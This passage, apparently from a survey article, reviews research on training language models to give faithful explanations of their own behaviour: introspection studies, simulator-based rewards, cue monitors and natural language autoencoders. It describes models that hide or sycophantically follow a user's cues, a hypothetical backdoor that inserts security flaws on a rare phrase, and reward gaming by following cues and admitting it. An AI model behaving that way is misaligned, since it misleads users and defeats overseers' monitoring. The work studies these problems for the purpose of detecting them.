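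But closely related models did just as well as Llama 3.1 8B at explaining its features. On the same features, Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. For Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-trained version gave better descriptions than the original, scoring 57.1 compared with 43.5. Li and colleagues found that how well one model explains another depends largely on how similar their activations are, and a model explaining itself is the extreme case.

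Some of the predictions also needed little access to the model's internals. When the researchers trained Qwen to predict the effects of replacing activations without giving it the replacement activations, it was right 59.9% of the time. This is only about four points lower than Qwen's accuracy with the replacement activations, and higher than Llama's accuracy with them.

Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With only 0.8% of the available features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower. Measuring and labelling features takes a lot of work, so needing fewer of them may be the most practical reason to have a model explain itself.

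### Approximate targets for ordinary answers

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a much cheaper measurement to explain everyday classifications, such as whether a social media post is positive or negative. They hid each word of the input in turn and calculated

influence of a word = P(model's answer | full text) − P(model's answer | text with that word hidden)

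In an invented example, a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.55 when "hate" is hidden, so the influence of "hate" is 0.40. If no other word has more influence, "hate" becomes the target explanation. Doi and colleagues trained models to give such explanations in three formats: naming the word, copying the text with the word blanked out, or replacing the word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early".

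They call these targets pseudo-faithful because the true reasons remain unknown. To test an explanation, they made the edit it implied and checked whether the model's answer changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model classifying posts, 34.2% of the targets that named a word passed, compared with 12.4% of the model's own explanations. The test understates how many explanations name the right word, because editing the most influential word alone may not change the answer.

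After training on 50,000 examples, the models' scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and format. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying posts, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when the explanation named a word, from 11.0% to 20.4% when it blanked the word out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it replaced the word. Training on the correct classifications instead improved the explanations little and often made them worse.

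The improvement carried over to other tasks mainly when the model named words, and not reliably in the other two formats. After training on posts, the 13-billion-parameter model's score for naming words rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics. Naming words was also the only format that improved consistently when the models could cite several words instead of one. However, training in one format often helped with the others on the same task, even though naming a word and rewriting a sentence look different.

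Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had just learned which words tend to pass the test. A model trained to name influential words in posts picked "hate", "love" and "not" in posts but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" in news headlines, so it hadn't memorised one list. However, the texts were short and had simple labels, and a list of influential words doesn't show how the model combined them.

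### Errors in the labels

A measured label is only as accurate as the tool that produced it. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that their judge had scored zero. They blamed about 44% of these scores on poor labels and 11% on the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explaining model. In one case, the feature was active for phrases such as "rather than". The official label was about technical and computational terms, while the trained model correctly described phrases that make comparisons or contrasts. The judge scored this description zero, and training on such a label would have pushed the model away from the better answer.

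Occasional mistakes in the labels may do limited harm, because a model trained on thousands of them mostly learns what they have in common. Li and colleagues also tested the descriptions by having a separate model use them to predict where each feature would be active. The trained model's descriptions scored 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the official labels.

Systematic errors won't average out in this way. A review that contains "great" twice is again a problem, because hiding either one leaves the other, and the model's answer may barely change. Doi and colleagues' formula would give both words a low influence even if together they decided the answer. A model trained on these targets could learn to leave repeated evidence out of its explanations, and a test that hides one word at a time wouldn't detect this.

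Planted facts can be wrong too, because planting sometimes fails. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' copies never showed the behaviour in tests, although they were labelled as having it. Removing those copies made no clear difference to the adapter. Plunkett and colleagues knowingly trained on the planted weights rather than the slightly different ones the models had learned. They suspected the differences came from common sense, and didn't want a model to improve its reports just by guessing those differences.

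### Learned facts or observation

A report's accuracy doesn't show how the model produced it. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught GPT-4o to choose condos with low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say that Macbeth dislikes high ones. The model could then state this preference the way it states the capital of France, without observing anything about how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and say they didn't test whether the models introspect. Shenoy and colleagues are similarly cautious about their adapters.

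Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. A report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation of the model's own processing. To show why accuracy isn't enough, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule could be very reliable, but it wouldn't represent the activations as the model's own.

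By this standard, Plunkett and colleagues' random weights rule out guessing from the input, but the model could still be retrieving a stored fact. Singh and colleagues also argue that the advantage Li and colleagues found comes from how the networks are built. A model already works with its own kind of activations, while a different model has to learn to translate them. The results for closely related models support this reading, since those models need hardly any translation.

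Newer experiments raise a similar doubt about models that detect changes to their own activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier reading its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. The sentence was thus easy to identify from the activations, and identifying it doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own processing.

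*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) examines the internals of models trained on the same kind of choices to find the source of their reports. It calls a report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it is also caused by the process it describes. If a model chose condos by one mechanism but described its preferences using a separate stored fact, its report could be faithful without being grounded.

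Qwen3 32B was trained on the characters' choices alone, with no examples of reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices followed the planted weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Accurate reporting emerged long after the model learned to choose according to the weights, and smaller Qwen models never reached it with the same training.

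The change seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. Removing the trained parameters layer by layer showed that the later version relied on layers about five or six earlier than before. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model. It reported its preferences much more accurately than when they trained all 40.

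They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each on a single character. One adapter in each pair was built on the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other on the later version. Both chose well, but only the adapter built on the later version reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their effect.

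This is inconclusive evidence against the idea that the reports come from an unrelated side effect of training. All the accurate adapters were built on the later version, so this comparison alone can't separate accuracy from the amount of earlier training. The scores also overlap too much to classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for unrelated reasons.

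Shared parts would not satisfy Singh and colleagues either, because a single stored fact, that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, could drive both the choices and the reports. The report would then be grounded even though the model never observed itself choosing.

### When the difference matters

For someone who only wants accurate explanations, it doesn't matter whether a true report came from self-observation or a stored fact. Grounding matters more because it affects whether the report will stay true. If further training changed Macbeth's ceiling preferences, a separate stored fact could go out of date, while a report that draws on the same source as the choices should change with them.

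Researchers can test this by changing the preference and asking the model again, without first settling what introspection is. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. Training models on fixed explanations of their original behaviour also changed their behaviour, and their explanations could match the new behaviour better than the old. For questions with hints, however, this happened only when training could change enough of the model. Rubin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that accurate reports can rely on signals that merely accompany the one the model is describing. Training on deliberate changes to the signals reduced this reliance, probably because the changes separate signals that normally occur together.

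Stored facts are also less useful for explaining individual answers. A model could have stored the fact that high ceilings generally make it less likely to choose a condo, and still pick a particular condo because of an irrelevant word in the listing, just as "greyish" changed an answer about a man sweeping the street. Plunkett and colleagues' training rewards an accurate account of the general preference, which would be the wrong explanation for that choice. Li and colleagues' hint labels come closer to what is needed because they record what changed the answer to a particular question.

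## Rewarding explanations that predict what the model does

Li and colleagues asked a model directly whether removing a hint would change its answer. People reading an explanation usually don't know which hint to ask about. They use the explanation to predict what the model would do in other cases, and researchers can check those predictions by running the model. Training can then reward explanations that lead to correct predictions, even if nobody knows the model's true reasons.

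This property, called counterfactual simulatability, is how well an explanation lets a simulator (a person or another model) predict the model's answers to related inputs. Rewarding it is similar to the reward in HD-RL, except that the simulator has to predict the model's answer, even when it is wrong, instead of reaching the right answer.

### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect this model to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is good, because it correctly describes a model that makes this mistake. If the model says that penguins can't fly, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

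Chen and colleagues defined two measures:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The four questions for which the explanation implies no answer don't count. An explanation could have perfect precision while covering only a few near-identical questions, so generality also matters. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions. In the experiments, precision and generality were almost uncorrelated.

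Annotators didn't always agree on which questions an explanation covers. One model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey wouldn't outlive a human. Some annotators thought this let them predict whether the model would say that turtles can outlive sharks, because the same method applies. Others disagreed, because the explanation doesn't give a lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation, combined with common sense, logically implied one.

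Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of between 77% and 84% on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, where guessing would be right about half the time. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than those they wrote afterwards.

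People also rated how plausible the explanations were. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.01 to 0.02, depending on the method), although different annotators' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on people's approval might not make explanations more predictive, and suggested using the simulators' success as the reward instead.

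This finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns two old models and compares only four explanations of each question. More recently, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reported that self-explanations helped a second model predict the behaviour of every model in the study.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped. If a question is easy, a simulator can answer it and assume that the model will do the same. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure people use the explanation rather than their knowledge of the world.

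Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with language models in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Their simulators had to predict a text classifier's labels for new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them, so a simulator that always picked the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators given only the names of the labels scored above 70%. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both.

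Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly. One task was to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their biographies. One method explained the dentist label by listing "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it, while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method.

Replacing the label names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" prevents simulators from relying on their own knowledge, but it also lets a worthless explanation score well by revealing which label is which. When Poché and colleagues included an explanation that only named the class the classifier had chosen, it scored higher than every real method.

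A better score measures how much the explanation adds. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor first works without the explanation and then with it, while everything else stays the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a simulator is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

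### A reward for mentioning what mattered

Cheah and colleagues base the reward on the counterfactual test, as with "secretly" in the story about Jordan, so they don't need a simulator. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows how this works for 100 invented cases.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
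|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 30 cases, reward 1 | 20 cases, reward 0 |
| Word didn't change the answer | 10 cases, reward 0 | 40 cases, reward 1 |

The mean reward is (30 + 40) / 100 = 0.70. To evaluate a model, Cheah and colleagues use the same correlation as Siegel and colleagues, which takes the row and column totals into account:

correlation = (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

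A model that never mentions the inserted word would get a mean reward of 0.50 here, because half the words made no difference. But most words inserted at random don't change an answer. If only 5 in 100 did, the same model would get 0.95. The model in the table mentions 60% of the words that matter and 20% of those that don't, so it would get only 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.79. At these rates, it gets a higher reward than the silent model only if more than a quarter of the words matter. Cheah and colleagues therefore kept sampling insertions until half of them changed the answer, which they had to do separately for each model.

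They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with two kinds of insertion: a random word, usually an adverb or adjective, that fitted the grammar, and an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The models answered first and then explained, and GRPO compared 16 explanations of each answer. The training questions came from e-SNLI and Social IQA. The table gives correlations on new questions from both datasets and on questions from two others, including StrategyQA.

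| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets, before → after | Unseen datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

Training worked well on familiar datasets, but only the models trained on opinions clearly improved on unseen datasets. A model can recognise a phrase about a teacher or friend in any dataset, but random words that matter are hard to tell apart from those that don't.

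Training on one kind of insertion transferred only weakly to the other in Llama, and almost not at all in Qwen. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and they take this as a hint that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. But their results table gives 0.057 for that combination and 0.178 for the reverse.

The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. Qwen's predictions for random words reached a correlation of 0.55 with the true effects on familiar datasets. Although these models had learned to detect the influence, they usually failed to mention it when explaining their answers, and often claimed that the word had made no difference.

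Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training and never updated these records. If training changes the model's answers, the reward may favour explanations that fit the old model. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old records.

An explanation can also mention a word without explaining its effect. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the researchers inserted "tutorially" into the option about giving them in an organised fashion, which changed Llama's answer. After training, Llama explained that Remy would be concise, without worrying about being "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward because it contains the word, but no reader would learn from it that "tutorially" had changed the answer.

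### Counterfactual Simulation Training

A simulator can check whether a reader would learn this. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied this idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method has five steps.

1. Make pairs of related questions. In one version, the researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and pair it with the same question without the cue. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". They keep these pairs only if the simulator would answer the new question differently from the model being trained, so that the simulator can't succeed by giving its own answer.
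2. Run the model on both questions.
3. Give a simulator the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. Collect good and bad examples. If the reasoning was unfaithful, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, for instance to state that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
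5. Train the model to make the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely, then repeat from step 2 for up to six rounds.

For a pair of examples, the loss in the last step is

loss = −w × log P(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × w × log(1 − P(bad reasoning and answer))

The weight w is larger when adding the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

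For cues, the simulator acts as a monitor that has to spot when the cue changed the answer. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because a monitor that never suspects the cue is usually right. Hase and Potts instead use

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that never flags the cue scores 0. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, by about 35 points out of 100. The score rose by at least 31 points on each of four other datasets. The monitor without the reasoning did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning rather than from changes in the answers. Task accuracy usually stayed within one or two points.

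In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that the answer is no. Before training, the model called the act minor in its reasoning and answered no. After training, it argued that most people would find the act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. The method discourages the model from hiding that it is following the user's opinion, but not from following it.

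Simulator accuracy improved much less on general questions, by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU.

Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason. They moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, without being told which cue would come up. When it guessed wrong, its description didn't help the simulator. Similarly, a model asked a general question isn't told which of its many reasons the next question will test.

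### Rewriting, and cues that argue against an answer

Rewriting was much more efficient than reinforcement learning alone. Hase and Potts compared the full method with a version that sampled eight pieces of reasoning per question and rewrote none of them. The monitor's score reached 78% in two hours with rewriting and took more than ten hours to reach that level without it. On cues that the model hadn't trained on, the score was 81% with rewriting and about 67% without. Reinforcement learning alone can only reward an admission if the model happens to write one, and it also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187.

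Rewriting succeeded almost every time with cues, where the copy only had to add that the cue mattered. But with general questions it succeeded 70% to 80% of the time at best, so the researchers combined it with 16 samples per question.

Turpin and colleagues used rewriting in an earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning (2025). It finds answers that a cue influenced without the monitor detecting the influence, has a language model rewrite the reasoning to mention it, and fine-tunes the model on the rewritten examples. When Hase and Potts compared this method with their own, verbalisation fine-tuning raised the monitor's score by 5 points and theirs raised it by 27. Their method also caused fewer false alarms, likely in part because it penalises the model for claiming an influence that wasn't there, while verbalisation fine-tuning mainly provides examples of mentioning one.

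Describing the simulation procedure in the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Larger Qwen models were no easier to monitor before training, but they gained more from it. The score on unseen cues rose from 35% to 61% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 35% to 70% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

The method largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as cues in favour of an answer (18% of the time, compared with 22%). Training raised the score for cues in favour from 34% to 72%. The score for cues against rose only from 53% to 57%, even though the researchers trained and tested on the same four cues and the model fitted its training examples perfectly. They suspect this is because language models handle negation badly.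 The model hadn't learned a general habit of reporting whatever changed its answer. Training on cues also didn't help with general questions, or vice versa.

### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

When an explanation fails to predict the model's behaviour, there are two ways to fix the mismatch. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, can change the explanation to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the explanation. The model describes in one session how it handles a type of input and responds in another to an actual input of that type. A program or a language model then scores how well the two agree, and reinforcement learning raises the score. A setting λ determines what changes:

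loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

If λ is 0, training targets only the explanations, and if it is 1, only the behaviour. At 0.5 it changes both.

The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce sequences of flips for every coin, but taught it to state the probability of heads for only 50 of them. They then used 40 of the other coins to train its explanations, and kept ten for testing. The reward for stating a probability p, when the model's own flips contained h heads and t tails, was

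reward = (h × log p + t × log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

Suppose the model flips a coin 100 times and gets 70 heads. Stating a 0.7 probability of heads earns a reward of −0.61, stating 0.5 earns −0.69 and stating 0.9 earns −0.76. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads, and nobody has to tell the model the true value. Plunkett and colleagues, by contrast, needed the planted weights as training targets for the condo preferences.

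The researchers used R² to measure how closely the stated probabilities matched the model's own flips. R² is 1 if every stated probability is exactly right and 0 if they are no better than giving the average for every coin. For the ten test coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are too few for a precise comparison, but using the model's own behaviour seems to have worked about as well as using the true probabilities.

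The second experiment was about refusals, where no formula can compute how well the model's explanation agrees with its behaviour. For a given type of request, such as those involving discrimination, the model described in two or three sentences which ones it would refuse. Eight copies of the model then judged whether its response to an actual request followed this rule. Each copy was told to favour or reject a different ethical theory, so a rule open to interpretation would get mixed verdicts. Early versions of the training had produced the rule "be safe" for every type of request, which predicts almost nothing because it fits almost any behaviour.

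To test the rules, Pres and colleagues had an auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, write two requests for each rule, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests that it should have refused according to its rules. After training on explanations alone, it refused 92% of them and answered 99% of those it should have answered.

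This is less impressive than it sounds, because the auditor chose its requests to fit the rule, and many of the new rules cover only extreme cases. In one example, a user asks for help finding applicants from minority backgrounds who might not fit a university's "traditional values". The original rule prohibited content that promotes discrimination, but the model offered to help. After training on explanations, the rule for the same type of request prohibited suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. The model still offered to help, and all eight judges now found this consistent with the rule. Moreover, almost any safety-trained model would refuse a request for an explosives recipe.

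A second test used 400 borderline requests that didn't depend on the rule. The auditor's normalised gain from reading the rules rose from −0.09 to 0.81, so the new rules did help it predict the model's behaviour. They may have helped mainly by showing that the model refuses very little, which would be enough to make good predictions if the model answered most of these requests. That is useful to an auditor, but a user who read the new rule still wouldn't learn that the model is willing to screen applicants by background.

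Training the behaviour instead made the model safer. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time rather than 15%. The model also refused 10% of harmless requests from real conversations, up from 1%. Its rules still predicted its behaviour poorly, with a normalised gain of −0.29. Pres and colleagues suggest that Gemini interpreted the rules differently from the Llama judges because the rules were still vague. With λ at 0.5, attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time and the gain was 0.66.

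The consistency score is the same whether the explanation changes to match the behaviour or the behaviour changes to match the explanation, so someone has to decide which to correct. If a model claims to refuse discriminatory requests but doesn't, most developers would want to correct the behaviour. But an auditor who wants to know what the current model does needs the behaviour to stay unchanged.

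### Behaviour that nobody planted

Cues and refusals are convenient to study because researchers know in advance what to vary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers' system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

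An AI investigator found such cases and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each, for about one or two dollars per case. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train two Qwen models to answer questions such as whether renaming the parameters would change their response. Both models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on questions about hints, which they hadn't been trained on. The training transferred more broadly than Cheah's or Hase's team found, probably because the training cases were so varied.

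However, the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which just read the conversation. In another test, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model could predict its own. The models had therefore learned to predict behaviour, but showed no sign of using private knowledge of themselves. Li and colleagues and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* both found an advantage for self-explanation, so the evidence is mixed.

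Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The 397-billion-parameter model got better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, from 59% to 68%, but the 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. On new cases, the explanations made specific, confident predictions that were often wrong, so they helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. The same explanation can therefore earn a high or a low reward depending on which simulator is used.

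### Is prediction enough?

A false explanation can lead readers to correct predictions. One example is the model that outputs "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "yard", but explains that race tracks aren't usually in yards. Readers will correctly expect "contradiction" for other pairs with a race track and a yard. A pair in which a dog is in a yard in both sentences would show that the explanation is false, since the model would still output "contradiction". But Chen and colleagues' rule would exclude this pair, because an explanation about race tracks doesn't imply anything about it.

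Changing one thing at a time, as with "secretly", is a better test of causes. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of such edits has identified causes in the input, but it doesn't describe what happened inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation. If two models gave the same answer to every possible input, the same explanation would score equally well for both, even if one worked the answers out and the other had memorised them.

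That may not matter for many purposes. A programmer who wants Gemma to read the function correctly only needs to know that renaming the parameters helps. But knowing how a model behaves isn't enough for someone who suspects it has a goal it hasn't yet acted on, because there is no behaviour to predict.

A more practical problem is that a score covers only the tested inputs. A model might add a security flaw to its code only when the request contains a certain phrase, which happens once in 100,000 requests. An explanation that leaves out the phrase would still predict 99.999% of the model's behaviour correctly, and adding more ordinary test inputs would hardly change the score. Chen and colleagues accept that their measures depend on which questions the language model generates, and Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviour for the same reason. The weak transfer from cues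 to general questions makes this worse, because good scores on one type of input are weak evidence of good scores on another.

Training on a model's reasoning can also make the reasoning less useful as evidence. When a model admits that it followed a user's opinion, the admission is informative partly because training didn't reward it. After such training, the model may make these admissions because monitors respond well to them. This danger is smaller here than with rewards for approval, because the reward depends on what the model did. If a model falsely claims that a cue influenced it, the simulator makes a wrong prediction and the model loses the reward.

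But the reward only covers influences that the researchers thought to vary. A model trained to be candid about professors' and users' opinions will sound candid in general, and readers may trust it about influences that nobody has tested. The training can also change the behavior it is supposed to reveal. Hase and Potts found that giving too much weight to helpful reasoning could make models follow cues more often, because the reasoning mostly helps when the model has followed a cue. The model can earn more reward by following a cue and admitting it than by ignoring the cue.

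Developers could reduce these risks by training only a separate explanation, as both Cheah and colleagues and Pres and colleagues do, and not the reasoning that comes before the answer. The separation isn't complete, because the same parameters produce both texts. Developers could also keep some kinds of cue out of training and use them only for testing. If a model admits that a kind of cue it never trained on influenced it, that is better evidence of honesty than if it trained on cues from one professor and admits the influence of another.

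## Rewarding explanations from which internal states can be rebuilt

A goal that a model hasn't acted on gives readers no behaviour to predict, but it may leave traces in the model's activations, which are numbers that researchers can record exactly. Nobody has correct descriptions of these activations to train on, and training on labels from other interpretability tools reproduces those tools' mistakes. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents a way to train without such descriptions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from those words. The first model gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

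An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and recover the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

### The objective and the training steps

An activation here is the list of numbers a model computes at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the model they want to understand unchanged and make two copies of it. The verbaliser receives an activation in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and outputs a list of numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

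error = average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction

At each step, the verbaliser writes several explanations of every activation in a batch. The reconstructor learns to predict the activation from each explanation through supervised learning. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. For openly available models, the researchers used GRPO to compare the explanations of each activation. The usual penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial version.

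Progress is easier to read on another scale:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the explanations bring it down to 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

The objective does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

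### How far "unsupervised" is accurate

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on explanations written by another language model. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. Claude listed the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. It had only the text, not the activations, so its answers were guesses. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", it wrote mainly about the need to complete the words "Joseon Dynasty".

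The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the guesses. After this stage alone, the two models together explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises that to between 60% and 80%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt steers Claude towards particular answers and introduces unknown biases. Even the layout of Claude's summaries, with bold topic headings, persisted after the later training.

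"Unsupervised" therefore describes the second stage well, since nobody labels or grades an explanation during it. It doesn't describe the first.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much the first stage matters by altering Claude's guesses. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 of 780 steps. In another, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its guesses, and the share of explanations mentioning it fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage takes up room without helping to tell one activation from another.

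False statements about the text persisted much more. Zhang and Turner had Claude write false guesses related to each snippet, trained a second NLA from them, and had another Claude model check both NLAs' claims against the text.

| Starting explanations | Variance explained after training | Accurate claims at the start | Accurate claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
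| Deliberately false guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, though one makes about ten times as many accurate claims. Part of the reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, even when told to make everything false. An NLA that started only from the final paragraphs of the ordinary guesses, which deal with that last word, reached 0.67. False claims can also carry information if they vary systematically with the text. The experiment shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't depend on accurate claims, though it used one small model and little training data, and Anthropic's own NLAs make far more accurate claims.

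### What the explanations revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring facts about a user that the text only implies. Scores rose as reconstruction improved, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that an NLA is necessary to solve them.

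The same NLA often produced false claims about the text. According to Zhang and Turner, its claims were true 64% of the time when they were about the general theme, 28% when they were about a named person or thing, and 24% when they were about a detail. For example, its explanation of text about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the text doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and checking anything important by other means.

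Used that way, NLAs helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

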